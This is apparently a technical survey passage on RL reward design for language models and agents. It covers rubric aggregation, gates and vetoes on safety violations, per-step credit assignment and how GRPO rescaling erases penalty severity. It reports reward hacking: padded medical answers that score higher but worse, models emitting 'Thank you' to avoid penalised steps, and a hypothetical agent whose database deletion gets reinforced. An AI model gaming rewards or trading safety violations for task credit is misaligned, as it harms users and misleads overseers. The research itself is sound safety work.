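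The evaluation used two measures on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising clinicians and kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

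The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed, on a scale of 100. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation subtracted 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed the score. An answer that omits the key recommendation but names one more item therefore scores higher than the original.

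### Making criteria hold together

Their alternative, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of medical care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause naming something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge passes a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria and does not trigger the clause. The reward is the weighted share of groups passed.

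This changes how much the model gains from improving on one criterion. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer satisfies criterion $i$, and let $w_k$ be the total weight of its group $k$. If the criteria are independent, the gain in expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$ per unit of $p_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_k}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product covers the other criteria in the group. Take a group of three criteria with 30% of the total weight. If the model satisfies two of them 90% of the time, going from never to always satisfying the third adds 0.24 to the expected reward. If it satisfies one of those two only 10% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.03. A weighted sum with equal weights would add 0.10 in both cases.

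The formula also implies that a safety requirement creates little incentive when it is grouped with a goal the agent rarely achieves. Suppose a designer groups "database intact" with "root cause fixed", and the operations agent fixes the root cause in 5% of sessions. The incentive to protect the database is then only 5% of the group's weight, because in the other 95% of sessions the group fails whether or not the database is intact.

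The main results, each averaged over three training runs, were:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original checklist, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
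| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method did slightly better but was still 17 points below the untrained model.

Length does not explain the loss of appropriateness, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. A penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, but that is a weak test when the rubric has 20 to 30 items, and a much larger weight might have worked.

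The results are weaker evidence for cancelling scores than they first appear. Partial credit within a group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the researchers don't claim that the strict version is better. A single score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist also did as well, even though it doesn't require an answer to meet every item. In all these versions, the model can no longer earn separate rewards for easy items. A model trained to copy example answers did better than any of them, reaching 66.3 on appropriateness with coverage close to ProRubric's, but it lost ground on medical and scientific exam questions.

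### How far to trust the model judges

Language models assigned all of these scores. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but did clearly worse on complex responses. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, but when another model wrote them, appropriateness changed by less than two points.

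The size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. A model from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of 8 points instead of 28. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different family, ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as the main judge but gave them all much lower scores. When judging medical answers without a rubric, both judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum. The main judge did so in 66% of the pairs where it picked a winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. They disagreed about whether ProRubric beat the untrained model.

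ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so a model can earn more by adding material. The trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. If everything is in one group, added material can't make up for a serious failure, but the model has less to learn from, as the lower coverage in the table suggests.

Under a weighted sum, appropriateness on a common set of criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

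### Essential criteria and prerequisites

Conjunction treats every criterion in a group as indispensable, but a designer can instead mark only a few as essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, Huawei, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion essential or additional. Where a program can't check the answer, a judge gives no, half or full credit. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Endless repetition or mixing languages also sets it to zero.

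Across three sets of training data, their method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks. Training only on whether the final answer was correct averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. These modest gains come from the whole method, which also changes how the reward is checked, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

A failure sometimes undermines only part of the remaining work. If the operations agent's repair didn't work, a clear report of the repair is worth little, but the disk it cleared is still clear. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, built a method called GEAR that uses such dependencies. A language model draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. GEAR then discounts a criterion whose prerequisite looks doubtful:

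$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j}\left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, the product runs over its prerequisites $j$, and $\hat{q}_j$ is the adjusted score of prerequisite $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that criterion $i$ keeps if prerequisite $j$ fails: 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that applies only when the prerequisite holds. If the clear report scores 0.9, the working repair scores 0.1, and the report depends strongly on the repair, the report's score drops to 0.25.

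Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with a hard gate on the same graph, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on medicine, writing and law:

| Rule | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

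The hard gate did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that the gate removes deserved credit when the judge's verdict is uncertain or wrong. In cases that people had labelled, GEAR kept 65% of the deserved credit, compared with 23% for the gate, and still removed most of the undeserved credit.

The benchmark scores call for some caution because they resemble the coverage measure that rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* while the answers got worse. The human evaluation is better evidence for GEAR. Evaluators compared 250 pairs of answers, one from a model trained with GEAR and one from a model trained with the weighted sum, and preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

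GEAR discounts only what depends on the failed criterion. If nothing in the graph links the deleted database to the other 99 tasks, those tasks keep their full value. This is sensible for grading answers, but it lets the credit for those tasks offset the deletion, which a designer worried about severe violations wants to prevent.

### Further damage after the gate has closed

Once a gate has closed, the score is zero whatever happens next, so further deletions do not lower it and repairs do not raise it, as under the two-entry lexicographic reward. Shen's flat penalty for any violation in a run's history also does not increase with a second deletion. But that penalty leaves the task score in place, so another violation that gets more work done would raise the reward, which cannot happen once a gate has closed.

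A session with one deletion receives the same reward as a session with ten, so the agent has no reason to learn to stop at one. Training doesn't actively encourage the extra damage, though. If other attempts at the task scored above zero, the update makes every action in the failed session less likely, including every deletion. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ended each run at its first violation, which rules out a second one during training but also means that the agent never practises repairing the damage.

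*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) is a benchmark of 50 tasks in two simulated banks that tests existing models and does not train them. Failing any mandatory requirement reduces an attempt's score to zero, which hides anything the attempt did well. Of 1,600 attempts by four recent models, 812 scored zero, 130 got partial credit and 658 passed completely.

In the nine tasks Rupawalla audited, all 41 attempts that broke an approval rule scored zero. In one, an agent transferred $51,800 when the bank had authorised only $43,650. In five others, the agent made the correct loan payment of $33,953.34, which was $20.47 less than the approved amount. The bank would presumably care far more about the unauthorised $8,150, but both kinds of violation received the same score.

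Different failures can each set the score to zero. On one task, all 32 attempts scored zero because the agents misjudged how much money was available to pay suppliers. If such a score were the training reward, an agent that had already made this mistake would lose no further reward by also making a payment without approval.

Rupawalla keeps the verdict on each criterion, so a person can still see which parts of the work succeeded, but a training algorithm that receives only the final score does not get that information.

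### False alarms and groups in which everyone fails

A judge's mistake on one criterion changes a weighted sum by at most that criterion's weight, but under a gate one false alarm cancels the whole score. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained was right on 95.0% of individual criteria but got every criterion right on only 87.3% of answers, which had about three criteria each. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each requirement that was met, a perfect session has a 60% chance of keeping its score with ten mandatory requirements and a 21% chance with thirty.

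A gate also fails when the judge misses a violation. When Yu and colleagues tested their judge on bad answers written to deceive it, it gave undeserved credit on 18% of the criteria.

Strict gates can also leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because every attempt at a task may fail and get the same score. If an agent passes a gate in 5% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the version with a single set of criteria gave every answer in a group the same reward about two-thirds of the time.

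Yu and colleagues partly avoid this by rescaling each criterion's scores among the answers to a question before applying the gate. With a pass threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5. An answer can pass the gate with one essential criterion only half met, so the best of these three failing answers can still earn a reward. This helps with a transcription that has a few wrong letters, but makes no difference if every attempt deleted the database and scored 0, because there is nothing to rescale.

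### Grading the failures

A designer can keep the rule that good work never offsets a violation and still distinguish between violations. For example, a clean session could score one point per completed task, while a session with a deletion would lose that credit and score −100 for each database left unrepaired. Deleting a second database would then lower the score by another 100, and restoring one would raise it by 100. The agent could also learn from differences in score within a group where every attempt went wrong. The sum of log-sigmoids has a similar effect. If a second deletion lowers the raw harm score from −4.6 to −9.2, the total falls by another 4.6.

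Grading failures requires the designer to choose numbers again, which a gate seemed to avoid. At −100 per deletion, the policy that completes 99 tasks still scores higher than the cautious one as long as it deletes the database in fewer than 30% of sessions. False alarms also do more damage, since a wrongly flagged session loses its credit and another 100 points.

The evidence for grading is encouraging but indirect. Partial credit barely reduced ProRubric's performance, and GEAR's gradual discounts did much better than a hard gate. But both experiments were about the quality of written answers, and neither tested whether an agent that has already caused serious harm goes on to cause more.

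### Vetoes on actions and rules in words

A gate can also act when the agent chooses an action, before any harm occurs. Balogh compares several versions in a small simulated world where an agent can bring people water or pursue a task of its own. One version multiplies the value the agent assigns to a harmful action by a number between 0 and 1. A large enough reward always outweighs this reduction. In Balogh's example, the agent takes the harmful action if a one-off reward exceeds 36 with a multiplier of 0.5, or 3,391 with a multiplier of 0.01.

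A veto removes harmful actions from the agent's options, so no reward, however large, can make the agent choose one. Balogh proves that if the agent's values can be arbitrarily large, a veto is the only rule that guarantees a harmless choice without changing the values of permitted actions. If those values can be changed, one can instead compress the values of harmful actions into the range from 0 to 1 and those of permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2, keeping the order within each range. Every permitted action then ranks above every harmful one, without using infinite numbers.

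A designer could score whole sessions in the same way, but a policy that sometimes deletes the database could still have the higher average score. Suppose a session with a deletion scores the number of tasks completed divided by 100, and a clean session scores the same plus 1. Every clean session then scores higher than every session with a deletion. But the policy that completes 99 tasks still has a higher average than the cautious one unless it deletes the database in more than 59% of sessions. The veto avoids this problem because it applies to each action separately, but it needs a check that recognises the harmful command before the agent runs it.

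Developers also write down such priorities. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models separates hard constraints, which the model must never break, from considerations that it should weigh against one another. A hard constraint resembles a veto on conduct, but readers cannot infer from it how the training reward is computed. A developer could train a model on the same constraint by setting the reward to zero after a violation, by subtracting a fixed penalty, or by asking a judge which of two answers follows the text better. Each method would allow a different amount of risk.

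## Assigning blame to one action in a long, mostly good record

The rule for combining scores determines the overall score of a session with a violation, but that score alone doesn't show which action was the violation. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which actions were responsible for a score. Basic GRPO doesn't address this problem, because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

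### A violation that training makes more likely

Suppose an agent receives 1 for completing a task and loses 0.3 for a violation. An attempt that succeeds but contains a violation scores 0.7. If its group averages 0.4, its advantage is +0.3 (before dividing by the standard deviation, which doesn't change the sign), and the update makes every action in the attempt more likely, including the violation. The penalty makes a clean success score higher than one with a violation, but on a hard task many attempts fail, so the group's average is low and a success with a violation can still score above it.

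These eight attempts, for example, average 0.4:

| Attempts | Score of each | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean successes | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Three successes with a violation | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Three failures with a violation | −0.3 | −0.7 |

The violation may still become less likely overall. If all six violating attempts contain the same command, issued in similar situations, three push the command up by 0.3 each and three push it down by 0.7 each, for a total of −1.2. Over enough attempts, an action becomes more or less likely depending on whether the attempts that contain it score better than those that don't. Once the group's average rises above 0.7, even a success with a violation has a negative advantage.

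But averaging takes many examples, and severe violations are rare. A company would want its operations agent to learn from the first database it deletes. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, so the group's average is about 0.5, and it commits the violation by accident in one attempt out of thousands. If that attempt succeeded, the update reinforces the violation by 0.2, and if the attempt failed, the update discourages the violation by 0.8. The mean of the two is −0.3, exactly the penalty, but after a single accident there is a 50% chance that the update reinforced the violation.

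If the violation raises the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, a penalty of 0.3 is too small to deter it, and more examples don't help. The method must then identify the responsible action and also change the reward for it, as Li and Shi do in *RLVP* with penalties for individual actions.

### Harm that appears long after its cause

Many algorithms do give different actions different credit, by counting only the rewards that follow each action and discounting the later ones. This works badly when harm takes time to appear. Suppose the operations agent deletes the only backups, and 500 steps later a disk fails and the company discovers that it can't restore its data. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty counts at the moment of the deletion for

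$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7% of its size. A penalty of 1,000 shrinks to 6.6, and seven tasks completed straight after the deletion are enough to offset it.

The last action before the discovery carries 99% of the penalty. If that action was a routine check of the database, the check gets about 150 times as much blame as the deletion, and the agent may learn not to check. A good baseline, such as a second network that predicts future rewards, reduces this error. If the network has learned that data without backups are at risk, its prediction before the check already includes part of the loss, so the check gets less blame.

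Setting the discount factor to 1 restores the full penalty, but also applies it in full to every action before the loss, including harmless ones. Recording the harm when the agent deletes the backups avoids the delay, provided that a monitor recognises the deletion as harmful at the time. Harm that appears after the session ends doesn't count unless someone adds it to the score later.

### Letting the worst step set the value

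Another approach is to use a process reward model, which judges the individual steps of a solution instead of only its result. Reinforcement learning usually adds up the step scores, which has the same weakness as summing over tasks, because good steps compensate for bad ones. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the minimum. Its method, PURE, applies the idea behind taking the minimum over a whole scorecard to the steps of one solution.

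If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ gets that score as its value. Steps after $w$ get 0, because they didn't lead to it. To implement this without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the step scores $r_i$ before the usual summation:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight, and the lowest scores get the largest weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the worst step keeps its full score and the others drop to 0, so the sum approaches the minimum. The experiments used $T = 0.1$.

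One of their examples is a nine-step answer to a mathematics problem. The first three steps plan the solution, the other six carry it out, and the first error is in step 5. Here $T$ is 1, which makes the effect milder than in training:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
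| Value, ordinary sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Value, transformed scores | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

If we ignore baselines, the ordinary sum makes the planning steps more likely and the calculations less likely, so the model can learn to plan without solving anything. The transformed scores make every step less likely, especially the first error.

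The sum also grows with each additional step that looks good. If step scores lie between −1 and 1, the sum over $n$ steps can be anywhere from $-n$ to $n$, while the minimum always stays between −1 and 1. For the operations agent, 99 steps at 0.9 and a deletion at −1 sum to 88.1, but their minimum is −1.

Cheng and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead, the model's best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, similar to the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers. Using the minimum also matched that method's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems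 raised the average to 53.3%.

The minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the models trained on step scores alone began to give answers such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. An answer without mathematics contains no mathematical error, and the process reward model, which scores each step without access to later ones, gave such steps high scores even though no solution followed. An operations agent could similarly avoid bad steps by doing no work.

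All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and applying it to safety violations is an inference. An error in a proof usually invalidates the conclusion, but deleting a database doesn't undo the disk cleanups before it. If the agent deletes the database halfway through its 99 tasks, the strict minimum gives every earlier action the same value as the deletion, −1. Comparison with clean attempts may eventually restore credit for the good work, but that again takes many examples. The minimum also weakens the penalty for further damage. With $T = 0.1$, a second deletion that scores −0.9 contributes only −0.24 after the transformation, because the first one gets most of the weight.

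### Moving credit between the steps of a session

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) redistributes GRPO's single advantage among the steps. A language model judge, GPT-5.4, writes criteria for each task after reading the agent's attempts. It marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable and cites the steps responsible. An attempt with $p$ passes and $f$ failures earns a reward of $(p-f)/(p+f)$, which GRPO turns into an advantage $A$ as usual.

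A step's quality $Q_j$ is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it. (A step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the cited steps.) Its weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$ if the attempt's advantage is positive and $1 - Q_j$ if it is negative. If step $j$ has $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together have $N$, each token in the step gets the advantage

$$a_j = A\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

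The total over all tokens is $AN$, as in ordinary GRPO. No weight is negative, so no step's advantage can have the opposite sign to the whole attempt's. Gandhi and colleagues regard this as protection against a judge that wrongly marks a step in a good attempt as bad, but it also prevents training from discouraging a violation in a successful attempt, even when the judge identifies it correctly.

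Suppose the operations agent's session has 100 steps of equal length, and the judge cites the deletion only for failures and every other step only for passes. If the session's advantage is positive, the deletion gets 0 and the other steps get 1.01 times the original advantage, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the deletion. If the session's advantage is negative, the deletion gets 100 times the original advantage and the other steps get 0, so training discourages only the deletion.

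So the outcome depends on whether the session scores above its group's average, and passing other criteria can make up for failing one. If one of 12 criteria is "database intact", a session that deletes the database but passes the other 11 gets a reward of (11 − 1)/12, or 0.83. A session that keeps the database but fails three other criteria gets 0.50. In a group with several sessions like the second, the one with the deletion has a positive advantage. If the deletion also helped the agent pass a criterion such as "disk space freed", the deletion has a quality of 0.5 and training reinforces it at about half strength.

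Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps in which the agent writes code to carry out requests such as approving payments. They measured success on 168 new tasks:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 69.4% |
| Random rewards | 74.0% |
| Checks of the actual outcome | 80.0% |
| Judge's criteria for each task, one advantage per attempt | 82.1% |
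| Judge's criteria for each task, credit moved between steps | 85.3% |

The redistribution itself accounts for 3.2 points. It added only 0.8 points when every task used the same fixed checklist, because the agent soon passed nearly every item and there were no mixed verdicts to guide how credit was divided. The repeated evaluations used checkpoints from one training run per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The researchers also acknowledge that better task performance doesn't show that credit reached the right steps.

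The fixed checklist included a safety-related rule against printing passwords and other secrets. The untrained agent broke this rule in about 82% of attempts, and step credit showed a clearer benefit here than on any other criterion. However, a printed password is easy to locate, and a cheaper judge might have missed more of the violations. When the trained model judged attempts itself, in a single pass without reasoning first, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed.

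### A separate score for each step

Discouraging a violation in a successful session requires a step score that can outweigh the session's advantage. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, get one from Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. They give it the log of an attempt and ask, for every step, whether the step made progress towards completing the task. They then standardise the probability $p$ and add it to the GRPO advantage:

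$$A_{\text{step}} = A + w\,\frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities over all steps in the group. The weight $w$ was 1 for household tasks and 0.3 for shopping.

Suppose eight sessions of 100 steps contain one deletion, which has a probability of 0.05, and every other step has a probability of 0.9. The added term for the deletion is then about −8.5. The GRPO advantage in a group of eight is at most about 2.6, so at $w = 1$ training discourages the deletion even in the best session.

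This example assumes that the model rates the deletion as a bad step. If the task is to free disk space, deleting the database does make progress, so asking the model only about progress could lead it to reward the deletion. Probabilities also can't fall below 0, so they don't show how harmful a step is. In the first round of household training, steps with no effect averaged 0.06, so a disaster could score only slightly lower. A developer would need to add a second question about harm, preferably with a graded answer.

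The method was very effective at teaching useful work. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on the household tasks rose from 66.3% under GRPO to 90.0%, averaged over three training runs. In rooms the agent had not trained in, it rose from 63.7% to 92.9%. In the shopping simulation, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Scoring the steps for one training run on the household tasks cost under $20. The step scores helped most early on, when every attempt failed on most tasks and the outcomes gave GRPO no information.

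Fan and colleagues found that a shopping agent's learning depended on which steps were compared with each other. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored lower than searches. When they compared all steps with a single average, the agent learned to buy less, and within three updates purchases fell from 39 to 23 in 128 attempts. They then compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. For an operations agent, a single average could discourage every kind of deletion, including clearing temporary files. Comparing deletions only with one another avoids this, but if the only deletion in a group destroyed the database, its score equals the group's average and it gets no penalty.

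Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, learn the step scores from the outcomes of whole attempts. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, on pairs of attempts at the same task, making the better attempt more probable and the worse one less so. The reward for action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

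where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's policy before the update and $\beta$ sets the scale. If the second model considers an action a tenth as likely as the policy does, the action's reward is $-2.3\beta$. Liu and colleagues standardise these rewards across the group and add them to the advantage of the whole attempt, so a bad step can end up with a negative total in a good attempt.

iStar raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in the shopping simulation from 77.4% to 86.5%. With a similar model that also processes images, it raised the success rate in a box-pushing puzzle from 86.3% to 91.7%. Both comparisons are with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO.

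No person has to label the steps, but someone still has to decide which attempt is better. If the session with the deletion ranks higher because of its 99 completed tasks, the second model learns to make the deletion more likely. If a session without the deletion ranks higher, the model can learn to discourage the deletion. But the two sessions also differ in many harmless ways, so the model needs several such pairs to isolate the deletion, which is a problem when deletions are rare.

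### Measuring how much each token changes the score

A reward model trained on whole answers can also supply scores for the parts. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the model on the answer as it grows and take the difference between successive scores:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\leq t}) - R(x, y_{\leq t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\leq t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. If the score is 0.2 before a token and 0.7 after it, that token's reward is 0.5. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel. RED therefore gives credit sooner without changing which policy is best, and good work compensates for a violation exactly as it did before.

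Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering, summarisation and a task that used two scoring models to make answers more helpful and less harmful. They report consistent improvements over training with one reward at the end. In question answering, a rival method that divided the reward according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than not dividing it at all.

The change in score from before an action to after it can be computed separately for a reward model and a cost model. If a session's cost is −3 just before the deletion and +10 just after it, the deletion has a cost of 13, and the 99 completed tasks don't reduce that figure. The method needs sensible scores for unfinished sessions, but ordinary reward and cost models learn only from complete answers. It also assigns blame to the step where the damage shows up in the score, so if the cost doesn't rise until a customer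 complains, the complaint gets the blame instead of the deletion.

### Harm caused by several ordinary steps

An agent can also cause serious harm without taking any step that looks wrong. Suppose the operations agent pauses the nightly backups at step 12 because a disk is nearly full. At step 40, to reproduce a customer's problem, it points the name "staging", which normally refers to a test copy, at the live database. At step 71 it runs the routine script that empties staging, which deletes the live data, and there is no recent backup. None of the experiments with these methods tested a case like this, but each method's design suggests how it would handle one.

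A process reward model that reads from left to right may give all three steps good scores. If it gives a low score to the later step at which the loss appears, PURE assigns that score to every earlier step. This penalises the three causes without anyone having to identify them, but it also penalises everything else the agent did before the discovery. RED would probably assign the penalty to the script or the discovery.

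DRACO's judge reads the finished session and can cite all three steps for one failed criterion. If the session scores below its group's average, those steps take most of the blame. If it scores above, DRACO can at most leave them out of the update. Fan and colleagues' decision model also receives the complete log, so a question about harm could identify an early cause even if the damage appeared much later. iStar scores each action given its history, so it could learn that the script is dangerous after "staging" has changed and harmless otherwise, but it would need enough sessions with that combination.

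Blaming all three steps equally would also put a heavy penalty on step 12, where the session looks like any other with a full disk, and so discourage the agent from pausing backups in general. At step 71 the history shows that "staging" now means the live database, so a penalty there can teach the agent to check the name before running the script.

It would be fairer to divide the penalty according to how much each step raises the chance of disaster. Suppose the chance is negligible at the start, 1% after the backups stop, 30% after the name changes and 100% after the script runs. A penalty of 1,000 would then be split into 10, 290 and 700 for the three steps. In a simulator, a developer could estimate these probabilities by restarting the session from each point many times and counting how often the data are lost. Cheng and colleagues note that others have scored the steps of mathematical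 solutions by this kind of sampling, and that it takes a great deal of computation. For an operations agent, the developer would also have to build a copy of the company's servers realistic enough for the same accident to happen.

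## How rescaling rewards weakens the signal of severity

Even when a score reflects how severe a violation was, rescaling can remove that information before the policy learns from it. Training algorithms usually rescale scores to keep updates at a manageable size. After rescaling, deleting a database can have the same advantage as misspelling a word in a report.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

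In 2015 a program called DQN learned to play a varied set of Atari video games using the same training settings. The games scored on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). DQN therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so the point and the ghost both counted as 1.

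An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it is rewarded rather than how much. Clipping worked well in most Atari games, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that it changes the objective and sometimes the behaviour. It would be disastrous for the operations agent because a penalty of 50 or 10,000 for deleting the database would become a penalty of 1, which the reward for restarting one service would offset.

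Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values the network learns to predict, and trains the network on the standardised values. Whenever these statistics change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. The network can therefore still predict different values for a loss of 10 and a loss of 10,000.

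Rescaling of this kind is often necessary. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent played 57 Atari games with unclipped rewards. Its median score was 101% of human performance with Pop-Art and close to 0% without it. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), multiplying all rewards in a simple game by 1,000 reduced a standard agent's score from 0.993 to 0.002, while an agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996.

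### A limit set by the size of the group

GRPO also standardises scores, but only within one small group of attempts, and it never converts the result back. Suppose one of $G$ attempts scores $c$ points below the others, which all score the same. The group's mean is $c/G$ below the score of the others, and its standard deviation is $c\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The advantage of the penalised attempt is

$$A = \frac{-c\,(G-1)/G}{c\,\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

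The penalty cancels out. In a group of eight, the advantage is −2.65 whether $c$ is 10 or 10,000. It is also −2.65 if the attempt lost 0.1 points for a spelling mistake. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives −2.47.)

This is the most extreme result possible, since no value in a group of $G$ can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a similar limit for Pop-Art and presented it as an advantage, because it protects the network from a sudden huge target. Their limit depends on how quickly the running statistics adapt. It is about 100 at their example rate, compared with about 2.6 for a group of eight.

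A larger penalty does have an effect when the other attempts differ, but mostly an unwanted one. Suppose seven sessions without a deletion complete 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 tasks, and an eighth completes 75 and deletes the database:

| Penalty for the deletion | Advantage of the session with the deletion | Advantage of the 90-task session | Advantage of the 60-task session |
|---|---|---|---|
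| 10 | −0.88 | +1.64 | −1.39 |
| 100 | −2.55 | +0.80 | −0.07 |
| 1,000 | −2.64 | +0.42 | +0.33 |
| 10,000 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.37 |

Raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 discourages the deletion only 4% more. It also nearly erases the difference between the best and worst of the other sessions, so the agent learns almost nothing from this group about doing the work well. If deletions are rare, few groups lose this information.

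### Frequent small gains against a rare disaster

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change which behaviour training favours. Suppose that in each group of eight attempts, four use a shortcut and score 1, and four are careful and score 0. In an ordinary group, each shortcut attempt has an advantage of +1, for a total of +4. If one shortcut attempt deletes the database and receives an enormous penalty, its advantage is about −2.65 and the other seven attempts get about +0.38 each. The four shortcut attempts then total about −1.5.

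One group with a deletion therefore doesn't cancel even one ordinary group. If each shortcut attempt has the same independent risk of a deletion, updates favour the shortcut on average until that risk reaches about 25%, however large the penalty. Without the division, a penalty above 100 would deter a shortcut with a 1% risk. The division also removes the size of the benefit, so shortcut attempts would still get +1 in ordinary groups if the shortcut gained only a thousandth of a point.

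This example holds fixed the share of attempts that use the shortcut, although that share would change during training. But there is experimental evidence that the division can change the outcome of training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a reward with a bonus for varied answers. The division shifted the answers' predicted probabilities at the end of training by up to 0.19. In groups of four and eight, a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the prediction. With only two attempts, the division preserves only which one scored higher.

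### Adding rewards before rescaling them

When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and then apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this discards useful distinctions. Suppose two attempts can each earn up to two rewards of 1. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If their totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better attempt earned both rewards instead of one.

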